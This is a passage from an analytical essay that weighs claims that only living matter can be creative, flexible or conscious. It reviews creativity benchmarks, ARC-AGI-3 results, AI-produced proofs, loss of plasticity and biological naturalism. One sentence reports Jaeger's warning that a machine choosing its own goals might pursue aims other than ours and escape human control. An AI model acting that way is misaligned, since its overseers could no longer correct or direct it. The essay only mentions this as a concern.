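Designers do make these choices, and bad ones can restrict what a program finds. But if anything a program discovers counts afterwards as having been implicit, no discovery could refute the claim. By the same standard, every use people have found for engine blocks was implicit in their muscles, their senses and the laws of physics.

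The same problem affects the claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own history. A program with a memory can respond to the same question differently on Tuesday than on Monday. The claim is true only if "inputs" includes everything the program has ever received, and then a critic could say much the same about how an animal's genes and experiences determine its behavior.

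Researchers can test part of this by asking programs for unusual uses of everyday objects. However, Roli and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation, and they call this objection "quite serious". They answer that the biological account explains more, because it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to call a bacterium an agent. But Kak's household machine would only have to be useful, and a robot that opens the coconut is useful whether or not it counts as an agent.

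### Why there is no proof

Kauffman and Roli call their case a "conceptual demonstration" and don't expect anyone to find a formal proof. They claim that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, doesn't apply to the new uses that arise in evolution. A proof of this would apparently have to use set theory itself.

Kauffman and Roli reason from the axiom of extensionality, which says that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Since nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are identical. They infer that the axiom fails for uses, and that without it there can be no sets of uses, no numbers and no equations.

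This seems to be a mistake. Under the axiom, two sets are identical if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can find out that they do. The axiom applied to the set of solutions in Fermat's last theorem even before the proof, when nobody knew whether that set was empty. The vagueness of "use" is a better reason for doubt. It isn't clear whether cracking a walnut on the block is a different use from cracking a coconut, so it isn't clear what the members of the set are. But many everyday words are vague, and that doesn't show that no program can do the things they describe.

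After ruling out general AI in this way, Kauffman and Roli consider a quantum account of mind. They think it plausible that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, have to do with the collapse of the wave function, in which a range of possible measurement results gives way to a single one. Their examples of engine blocks and swim bladders don't support this idea. It also fits badly with the rest of their article, where they say that quantum theory, like Newton's physics, starts from a space of possibilities fixed in advance. If a fixed space prevents algorithms from finding new uses, it isn't obvious how quantum theory would help a mind find them.

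### Simulating an organism

Could a programmer simulate self-making? Jaeger grants that patterns in a computer can produce copies of themselves, which researchers have known since the work of John von Neumann. He also grants that some programs can redefine their own rules, and that these can capture the circular organization of a cell. Roli and colleagues add that others have already modelled Rosen's diagram in a program.

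Jaeger still thinks that a simulated organism would fall short of a real one, partly because of a result of Rosen's. According to Roli and colleagues, Rosen proved that a system with organizational closure has no largest model. They take this to mean that every formal model leaves out some of what the organism can do. People can extend the model to cover a new behaviour, but the process never ends. This resembles Gödel's theorem and raises a question similar to the one about Penrose. To show that organisms do something no program can do, someone would have to show that no program could keep extending its own model as well as an organism copes with new situations, not just that each model has gaps.

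He also points out that computers separate hardware from software, while cells don't. A cell reads its genes with enzymes that it makes by reading those same genes. The last step, protein folding, depends on physics and on the fluid in the cell, and the genes contain no instructions for it. A program doesn't build the chip it runs on, and neither would a simulated cell.

This is a real difference between a cell and a simulation of a cell, but it may or may not affect the ability to find new uses for things. Roli and colleagues offer some evidence from Avida, a computer world in which small programs compete, copy themselves and evolve. Some of these digital organisms became parasites, and some learned to use new nutrients, but only because the simulation's designers had made those things possible sources of food. Roli and colleagues say that simulations like this always tend to get stuck at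 a certain level of complexity.

They take this to be a limit on all algorithms, but it could instead be a limit on simulations with very simple physics. In the real world, nobody had to label anything as food. Whether something can nourish an animal depends on its chemistry and the animal's, and a detailed enough simulation might work the same way. A defender can reply that somebody would still have to fix the laws of the simulated chemistry in advance, but the laws of real chemistry presumably didn't change when a lung became a swim bladder.

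The underlying disagreement is therefore about physics. Jaeger holds that organisms break no physical laws but behave in ways that nobody could predict from those laws, even in principle, because they keep building new constraints. If he is right, a perfect simulation of an organism's physics might still not do what the organism does, but if he is wrong, it could presumably find new uses too. The engine block example doesn't show whether he is right, since the block's weight and hard corners are enough to explain why it cracks coconuts.

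### What "impossible" means

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a related argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). According to the University at Buffalo's summary, they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. They count turbulent water as a complex system and think nobody can calculate its flow. They too conclude that general AI is impossible.

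In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) replies that "cannot" can be epistemic, meaning that people don't currently know how to do something, or logical, meaning that nobody ever could because the idea leads to a contradiction, as a program that solves the halting problem does. Landgrebe and Smith need the logical sense, but Rapaport thinks they support only the epistemic one, mostly by describing the limits of existing mathematics. They do argue that a sufficiently new mathematics is impossible, but they rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton might have ruled out calculus in the same way.

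Rapaport also doubts that a machine would need a complete model of the brain. Human drivers have accidents, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it had fewer serious ones. Every model leaves things out, and so does every person's picture of the world. He thinks leaving things out may even be necessary, because an agent that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say nobody understands how even a parrot looking for food copes with a situation it has never met, so nobody knows how to reproduce the ability at any level of accuracy. They trace this to the limits of human mathematics, which can describe regularities but not irregular behaviour.

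This argument is better than the one about perfection, but it assumes that engineers have to understand an ability before they can reproduce it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Rapaport thinks language models only appear to understand what they produce, but nobody has shown that the abilities they lack are uncomputable.

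His distinction also applies to the engine block. Nobody can list all its uses, but that is a fact about what people know. Roli and colleagues need the stronger claim that no algorithm could find the uses one by one, as people do.

### An outdated idea of a machine

The computer scientist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin think the whole contrast between organisms and machines may be out of date. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), they go through the usual differences one at a time and argue that most of them apply only to old machines.

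Engineers now also use evolutionary algorithms to design machines, which weakens the supposed distinction between designed machines and evolved organisms. These algorithms produce random designs, score them, and replace the worst with altered copies of the best. Engineers have evolved jet engines and robots in this way. Evolved robots often do what their makers wanted in ways that nobody expected. Some of these algorithms look for new designs rather than a particular behaviour.

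Another claim is that machines have separate hardware and software. Bongard and Levin mention a soft robot that can recover from an injury faster by twisting its body into a new shape than by learning a new way to walk. In other robots, the physics of the moving body does some of the computing. In DNA computing, the same molecules can both store and process data. Bongard and Levin also cite their own small structures made of frog cells, with a shape designed by an evolutionary algorithm.

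Machines aren't always easy to understand either. People who helped develop the standard method of training neural networks have admitted they are baffled by how well it works. This counts against Landgrebe and Smith, since engineers can evidently build things they can't fully explain.

Bongard and Levin accept that organisms and machines still differ. A tadpole's cells, tissues and organs each pursue their own goals while the whole animal swims, and machines don't yet have anything like this. They see no fundamental reason why engineers couldn't build it, but that is a forecast.

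Their new definition of a machine is very broad. It covers any system that extends an agent's ability to change the world, as long as the system was designed or evolved and people can work out how to control it. Domesticated animals such as dairy cows therefore count as machines. The definition may be useful for research, but it can't show that silicon can do what a cow does.

Jaeger gives an organicist reason to keep the distinction. Organicists think we can understand living things only as organized wholes, and Bongard and Levin call themselves organicists. For Jaeger, a machine is a mechanism with a purpose that someone else gave it. A lawnmower exists to mow somebody's lawn, while a bacterium has no purpose except to stay alive. By this standard, most of the new examples are still machines. People decided what the evolved robots had to do, and the soft robot didn't grow its own body.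 Bongard and Levin's closest answer is machines that print and assemble almost all their own parts, but those machines don't have to keep doing so to survive.

I think Jaeger's distinction still holds, but it is about self-making, not flexibility. The soft robot found a way to recover that didn't depend on being alive. It needed a physical body, since a program without one has no shape to change, but it didn't need cells. If such examples show an advantage over pure software, the advantage belongs to physical matter in general.

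Even the biological theory doesn't depend on a particular material. Jaeger writes that living and non-living matter differ in "organization rather than composition". Kauffman and Roli give the example of a set of nine peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. The first peptide joins two fragments to make another copy of the second, the second does the same for the third, and so on until the ninth makes another copy of the first. The set keeps making itself as long as someone supplies the fragments, and Kauffman and Roli say it has the kind of closure they find in cells. Closure therefore doesn't require cells. It also doesn't seem to be enough for improvising, since nobody claims that the peptides find new uses for anything.

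Jaeger and his colleagues come close to Kak's practical proposal. Roli and colleagues suggest building robots from living cells as one way to overcome the limits of algorithms, and Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates general AI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. But they also warn that a machine that really chose its own goals might not share ours, and that people might not be able to control it. This would be a serious drawback in Kak's household machine, because its owner wants it to find new ways of getting dinner cooked, not to choose different goals.

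## Measuring creativity and flexibility in computers

People can measure how well computers perform now without settling what computers could never do. To measure creativity, psychologists mostly test divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point. Researchers now give the same tests to language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

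### Unusual uses and unrelated words

In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and raters judge how original the answers are. The task is much like the engine-block problem, but done on paper. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) draws on an experiment that added a control task, in which people listed typical characteristics of such objects. Comparing the two tasks helps to separate inventing a new use for a brick from remembering what bricks are like.

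Rating thousands of answers takes a long time, so programs now do some of the rating. Scores from one of them, OCSAI, had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). That is good agreement, though it leaves about a third of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

Nobody has to carry out the ideas, so an answer can score well even if it wouldn't work. The task may also overstate how creative language models are. Psychologists have been collecting uses for bricks for decades, and some of their lists are probably in the models' training text. An answer that a person thinks up during the test may have appeared in that text many times.

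In the Divergent Association Task, a simpler test, people write down ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. A computer scores seven of them, which allows for up to three invalid words. For this task, *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, instructs the model not to use names and to consider every meaning of each word.

To score the list, the computer looks up a vector for each word, a long list of numbers that depends on which other words tend to appear near it in ordinary text. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors. The semantic distance *d* between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Seven words form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and the score is 100 times the mean distance:

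score = 100 × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₂₁) / 21

Suppose somebody writes "cat", "dog" and five words that have nothing to do with animals or with each other. As made-up numbers, let the distance between "cat" and "dog" be 0.2 and the distance for each of the other 20 pairs be 0.9. The distances add up to 18.2, so the score is 86.7. If a less obvious word replaced "dog", all 21 distances might be 0.9, and the score would be 90.

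The task is quick and needs no raters, but it doesn't require the words to be useful. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found that leading language models scored lower on it than two baselines with no creative ability. A test on which uncreative systems can outscore leading models isn't a valid measure of creativity in machines, though psychologists may still learn something from it about people, who find it hard to be random.

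Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a conditional version, in which the words also have to suit a given context. Smaller models often scored as the most creative. More advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel answers, perhaps because their training rewards suitable answers over unusual ones. Creativity requires both novelty and appropriateness, so better models may be improving at only one of the two.

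### Average people and professional actors

Some studies find that people do better than models on divergent thinking, and others find the opposite. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* attributes the conflict to differences in method. It also criticizes comparing "humans" with "machines" as too simple, and divides its human participants into a more creative and a less creative group.

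*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) makes a similar division. Its test starts from a seed word and scores a chain of free associations by how far apart the words are in meaning. The human participants were a representative sample of American adults and a group of professional actors. The researchers gave the same seed words to models from the top 20 of a public leaderboard and to models ranked around 75th out of 234.

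The leading models did about as well as the general sample. The small difference between them could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.52), though this doesn't prove they are equal. The leading models clearly beat the middle-ranking ones, but the actors did better than every other group. Someone who wanted the best ideas might therefore still have preferred an actor to a computer, though the study dates from October 2025 and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

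The uses task and the word task both score one list at a time, so they can miss a lack of variety across lists. A thousand people will think of a great many uses for a brick between them, but a thousand copies of one model may think of much the same uses because they share the same training. Models from different companies may overlap too, since they learn from much of the same text. Each list could then look original next to a typical person's, even if all the lists together contained few ideas. This matters most to someone who wants ideas that are new to history, because an idea that everyone else has also been given is no longer new.

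### Games without instructions

A test of flexibility has to keep producing new situations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the most ambitious attempt at this, 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win.

The designers tried to make sure that neither knowledge nor luck would be enough to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", only things like objects that move, collide and bounce. A level is allowed only if random play wins it no more than once in 10,000 tries. The designers also checked for games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

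Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score rewards players for learning quickly. A model that completes a level in *a* actions gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, where *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25%, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. A model gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

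When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That is low even under the harsh scoring formula, since a model that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people did, would have scored 6.7%.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and the Standard one lets every model carry forward its own notes. With a second harness, which also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with this harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline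 on 96% of levels.

The lower figure is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. The higher one may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who also keep their train of thought from one move to the next. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game, which it used to record where things were and plan its next moves.

It is less clear how new the games were to the developers. The official games are private, but their format has been public since March, so a company could train its models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The puzzles' creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks the pattern fits training on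 that kind of game, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Nobody has shown that Astra had such training, but it came out even later than Opus 5. Some of its success may therefore be due to earlier learning and not to flexibility, though people who grew up with video games have had some practice too.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also change only when the player moves, whereas milk on a stove keeps heating, so a high score is only weak evidence that a machine could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

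### New mathematics

Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine could find mathematical truths that nobody had instructed it to work out. Mathematics is a good place to look for machine creativity because people can usually tell whether a result is new, and a proof is either valid or not.

Many of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Software checks every step of the code and rejects any that doesn't follow. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the problem they meant to solve. The main claims of the autumn have gone through very different amounts of checking:

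- On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.
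- On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, in any number of dimensions. It also announced a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It released both so that experts could start to work through them.
- The same day, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They had checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but wrote of the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The second half of the prize problem remains open.
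- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. A later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, states that nobody outside the team has yet reported confirming that the code proves the real hypothesis. The specialists may have checked only that the code runs without errors.

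Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a second result about the fluid equations that day, but they haven't yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. The Yang–Mills result has the clearest outside confirmation of all these results, though the physicists vouch only for its code, not its ideas.

Where a proof came from matters more for judging creativity than for judging whether the proof is correct. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the origins of the September proof were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

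The announcements are also a biased sample, like the chemists' dreams. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August and put the cost of each at under $2,000, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. We would need to know the number of failures to judge how reliable the systems are, but not to judge whether a machine can ever find an important new theorem, since one success is enough to show that it can.

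### Research without an answer key

A proof can be checked definitively, but most creative work has no such test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (models that can use tools and work by themselves for long periods) on two research questions from papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

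Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the scientists' own, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality.

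The agents did badly when a hypothesis ran into problems. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up its hypotheses after a few small experiments and wrote a paper claiming that the approach couldn't work, which one of the scientists called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, often for the faults that the scientists later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the research.

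Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, but nobody has reported such a test of Astra. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment, or stuck to their first ideas. The distinction may not matter much for Kak's argument, since a machine that can't abandon a bad plan isn't very flexible.

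### Networks that stop learning

Someone who solves a new puzzle today can usually still learn new things next year, but an artificial neural network may become less able to learn new things as its training continues. This decline is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024), like other researchers before them, found it in standard networks trained on long series of tasks. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation, in which early tasks push the network into states it can't leave through its usual training.

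This gives some support to Kak's old idea that a computer settles down and stops responding to the world. The best-known remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps part of the network fresh:

1. The network learns in the usual way, by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors.
2. For each internal unit, the program keeps a running average of how much the unit contributes to the rest of the network. This depends on the strength of its outgoing connections and usually on the size of its output.
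3. The program resets the units that contribute least, as long as they have had enough time to learn something.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the second step for robots so that it favours units with more room to change. On a set of simulated movement tasks, however, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that the remedy generally did no better than the ordinary method. The main difficulty in those tasks seemed to be keeping what the network had learned, not learning more.

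The problem may also be less serious outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, while the real world often changes gradually. Making the change gradual effectively reduced the loss of plasticity. This would help a robot adapt as its owner grows older, but perhaps not when it moves to a new home.

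Language models in everyday use mostly avoid the problem because their connections usually stay fixed until the developer trains them again. Anything new goes into notes or the current conversation. Notes were enough for Astra to learn many of the games, but a game takes a person minutes rather than years, so engineers haven't yet matched the brain's ability to keep learning for a lifetime. Experiments would have to show whether living neurons in a dish do better.

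### How much of the claim is left

If "sufficiently flexible" means working out an unfamiliar puzzle game about as quickly as an ordinary person, Astra seems to have refuted the claim that only biological machines can be sufficiently flexible. Anyone who suspects that it had practice on similar games can ask for a different kind of game, but should choose it before seeing the result. If "sufficiently creative" means producing new and valuable mathematics, the autumn's proofs probably also refute the claim about creativity. If the standard is instead Kak's household machine or a good research scientist, both claims survive for now, but only because no machine has met that standard yet.

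Testing the more moderate claim, that biology is the best route, would require comparing computers with engineered tissue, but these studies compare computers with people. They do suggest that brains are cheap to run. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and estimated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's two best runs cost roughly $340 and $475 per game. But engineers can't obtain a working human brain to use as a machine, and low running costs would be no advantage in engineered tissue that couldn't play the games.

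The historical claim, that only biology is known to have produced creativity and flexibility, was reasonable when Chollet made his version of it in 2019. It is now false for unfamiliar puzzle games and, if the checks hold up, for some important mathematics. It still seems true of open-ended work lasting weeks and of learning lasting decades.

### Recombination and goals

A defender of Kak could accept all these results and reply that the systems merely recombine what people have already done and set no goals of their own. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use cooking to illustrate this kind of recombination. Flour and milk make dough, dough makes bread, and bread makes crumbs for the next dish. The number of possible dishes grows rapidly, but the cook is still recombining ingredients within a fixed space of problems. Organisms, they argue, can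 also change that space and pursue entirely new goals.

One of their examples is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in water containing barium. The worm grows a new head that works despite the barium, by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. As far as anyone knows, its ancestors never had to deal with barium. This is an excellent example of flexibility, and no current computer repairs itself like that. But the worm shows what cells can do to stay alive, which is very different from cooking dinner or proving theorems.

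The autumn's mathematical work gives the defender some support. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that with ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s", which suggests that the problem needed more labour rather than a new kind of idea. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, though he says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

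Still, nobody would have called a human mathematician uncreative for finishing Balaban's work. Boden counts new combinations of familiar ideas as one kind of creativity, and Turing doubted that anyone's ideas are free of what they were taught. The defender would do better to argue that machines haven't yet shown transformational creativity. That may be true, but it is hard to judge while nobody fully understands the proofs. Those 1,147 pages may or may not contain a change in the rules as important as Kekulé's.

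The point about goals is stronger. The instructions for ARC-AGI-3 don't explain how to win, but they do include the sentence "Your goal is to win." Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the research questions. Finding a problem worth solving is a large part of creative work, and none of these tests measures it. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that only cells could find such problems. Pezzulo and Levin themselves want engineers to build the principles they find in organisms into artificial systems.

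## Deciding whether consciousness needs living matter

Kak concludes that people should build structures that are or could become conscious. That conclusion needs evidence about whether a machine experiences anything, but puzzle games, proofs and lists of uses for a brick test only what a machine can do.

### Ability and experience

An imitation of an intelligent act is often as good as the act itself. Computers do play chess, as Seth points out, even if they don't understand the game as people do. But imitating an experience is different from having it, since an actor can imitate a toothache perfectly without being in pain. A computer could therefore be as creative as any person without feeling anything, and showing that computers can never feel would not invalidate the theorems they have proved.

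A being can also have experiences without having much ability. A newborn baby probably feels cold and hunger, but it can't solve puzzles. So even if only living matter can be conscious, engineered tissue that is conscious might not be good at anything.

Consciousness and intelligence may go together in practice. Seth suggests that regret, unlike disappointment, requires the ability to weigh one plan of action against another. Writing in 2025, he also lists abilities that seem closely connected with consciousness in people and that AI was then bad at, such as coping quickly with new situations and learning from little data. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) go further and hold that, although consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, the features that theories treat as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those that general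 intelligence needs.

This is the best available support for the link missing from Kak's argument, but it is weak. Astra has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed, which looks like the first ability on Seth's list. Either Astra is conscious or the ability doesn't require consciousness, and we can't tell which from its scores. Engineers may also be able to build the ability without consciousness. Seth thinks it is reasonable to build useful functions that work differently enough from their human versions to keep the risk of consciousness low.

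### Searle's causal powers

The philosopher John Searle introduced the name "biological naturalism" for the view that brains produce consciousness through their biology. His best-known argument against the rival view, that running the right program is enough for a mind, dates from 1980 and is about understanding. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the rules specify, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough for a mind.

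The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. A person can understand English although none of her neurons does, and the man, the book and the room together might likewise understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and would still understand nothing. His critics can say that the man would then be carrying out a process that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't. This sounds odd, but that doesn't show it's false.

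Searle held that brains have causal powers that produce consciousness, much as stomachs have the power to digest, and that running a program doesn't give a machine these powers. Seth makes a similar point: nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm. A comment in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the opposite example of a simulated calculator, which really does add.

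Both examples are correct. Simulating a computation, such as addition, produces the real thing, but simulating rain doesn't produce rain, because rain isn't a computation. The examples don't show whether consciousness is a computation, so anyone who claims that a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious has to argue that consciousness is one.

Searle allowed that other materials might have the same powers as brains, and he regarded this as a scientific question, like which materials can carry out photosynthesis. But he didn't identify the powers, so an engineer who accepted his view wouldn't know what to build.

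### Bodies that have to stay alive

Seth tries to say what it is about living things that matters. His argument starts with perception and ends with the chemistry of single cells:

1. The brain doesn't simply read off what is out there from the senses. It guesses what is causing the signals it receives and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. What a person experiences is the content of the brain's best guess.
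2. The brain also makes guesses about the body, such as its temperature and heartbeat. Here the main purpose is to keep the body in working order.
3. Emotions and moods are experiences of this regulation. They feel good or bad because the body can be doing well or badly.
4. Regulation doesn't stop at the level of the whole body. Each neuron has to keep itself alive too, and some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals.
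5. So there is no clean line between the processing that produces experience and the living matter that does the processing.

Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and the signals indicate 38 °C. It could change its prediction to 38 °C, which would be accurate but might let the body overheat. Or it could keep the prediction at 37 °C as a target and make the body sweat until the signals match it.

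Seth connects this with the cell's own struggle to survive by using the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory starts from the surprisal of a signal *s*, which is −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the signal's probability according to the organism's model of how things should be. For example, if a signal of normal temperature has a probability of 0.9 and a signal of dangerous fever has a probability of 0.001, their surprisals are about 0.1 and 6.9. An organism that keeps its average surprisal low stays within the narrow range of states in which it can live.

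An organism usually can't work out surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the signal. It can work with another quantity, the free energy *F*:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D* measures how far the organism's guess about the causes is from the best possible guess. It is never negative, so the surprisal can't be higher than *F*. Improving the guess lowers *D*, and acting to bring about the expected signals lowers the surprisal. Under some simplifying assumptions, lowering *F* amounts to reducing prediction errors. Seth thinks metabolism, self-maintenance and perception all minimize free energy, possibly in the same physical sense, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means.

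A thermostat also has a target and acts to reach it, but presumably feels nothing. Seth can answer that a thermostat doesn't have to keep producing its own parts, as a living cell does. But bacteria have to do this too, and he doesn't claim that they are conscious. He says there can be life without consciousness, just as there can be wind without a storm. So something else must distinguish conscious organisms from the rest. He suggests that it might be the way some organisms combine many signals from inside and outside the body to survive, but he leaves the question open.

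He distinguishes two conclusions. One is that people can understand consciousness only in light of their nature as living things. The other is that consciousness depends on living matter. He says the first is easier to defend, and his argument supports it better. If emotions help regulate the body, that explains why fear feels different from seeing a blue wall, but not why a machine without a body to regulate couldn't consciously see the wall.

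Seth also mentions the biochemist Nick Lane, who connects feeling with the electric fields that cells maintain through their metabolism. Lane proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that provide cells with energy. Even if they do, the effect would be hard to interpret, because disrupted mitochondria might remove consciousness just by leaving neurons without enough energy to do their usual work. Similarly, unplugging a computer stops its calculations, even though calculation doesn't require electricity.

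### The critics' dilemma

Kleiner writes in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI. They also build robots with bodies, and chips that use continuous processes and precise timing.

Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they name a property that engineers can build into a machine, they may soon have to call some machines alive. If they name only properties that machines don't have yet, they will have to change the list whenever engineers catch up. Kak's claim about pigeons that recognize trees went out of date in this way.

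Kleiner's solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. Functionalists hold that every being that can feel pain fits a certain kind of formal description, such as a program. Biological naturalism would then be the claim that no formal description captures what all such beings have in common. If that claim is true, and people need a formal description of whatever they produce, they can't deliberately produce consciousness.

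This avoids the dilemma, but it describes only what consciousness isn't and doesn't explain what living matter contributes. It also applies more to computers than to engineered tissue, because a biologist can grow a neural organoid without a complete formal description of it, since the cells largely organize themselves.

Seth's article suggests that he would accept the first half of the dilemma. He says that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, but he doesn't require life to be based on carbon, so a machine without cells might qualify. This matters for Kak's proposal because an engineer could accept Seth's argument and still work with silicon, provided that the result maintained and produced itself.

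Other replies object to drawing a boundary at all. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can run on, given hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems. That seems right as a warning against certainty, but such abilities aren't evidence of experience. *Steam-engine naturalism* takes Seth to be refuting the possibility of artificial consciousness, but he claims less than that, and says his case isn't watertight and may be wrong altogether. He apparently still holds his main idea, since he called a 2026 article in the same journal *The stuff matters*.

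The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that it often isn't clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why that property should matter. Some biological naturalists think that computers lack a kind of sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. Kak's argument is of this type, so the evidence from puzzle games and mathematics can count against it in a way that it can't against a claim about living matter as such.

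### Material that matters but needn't be alive

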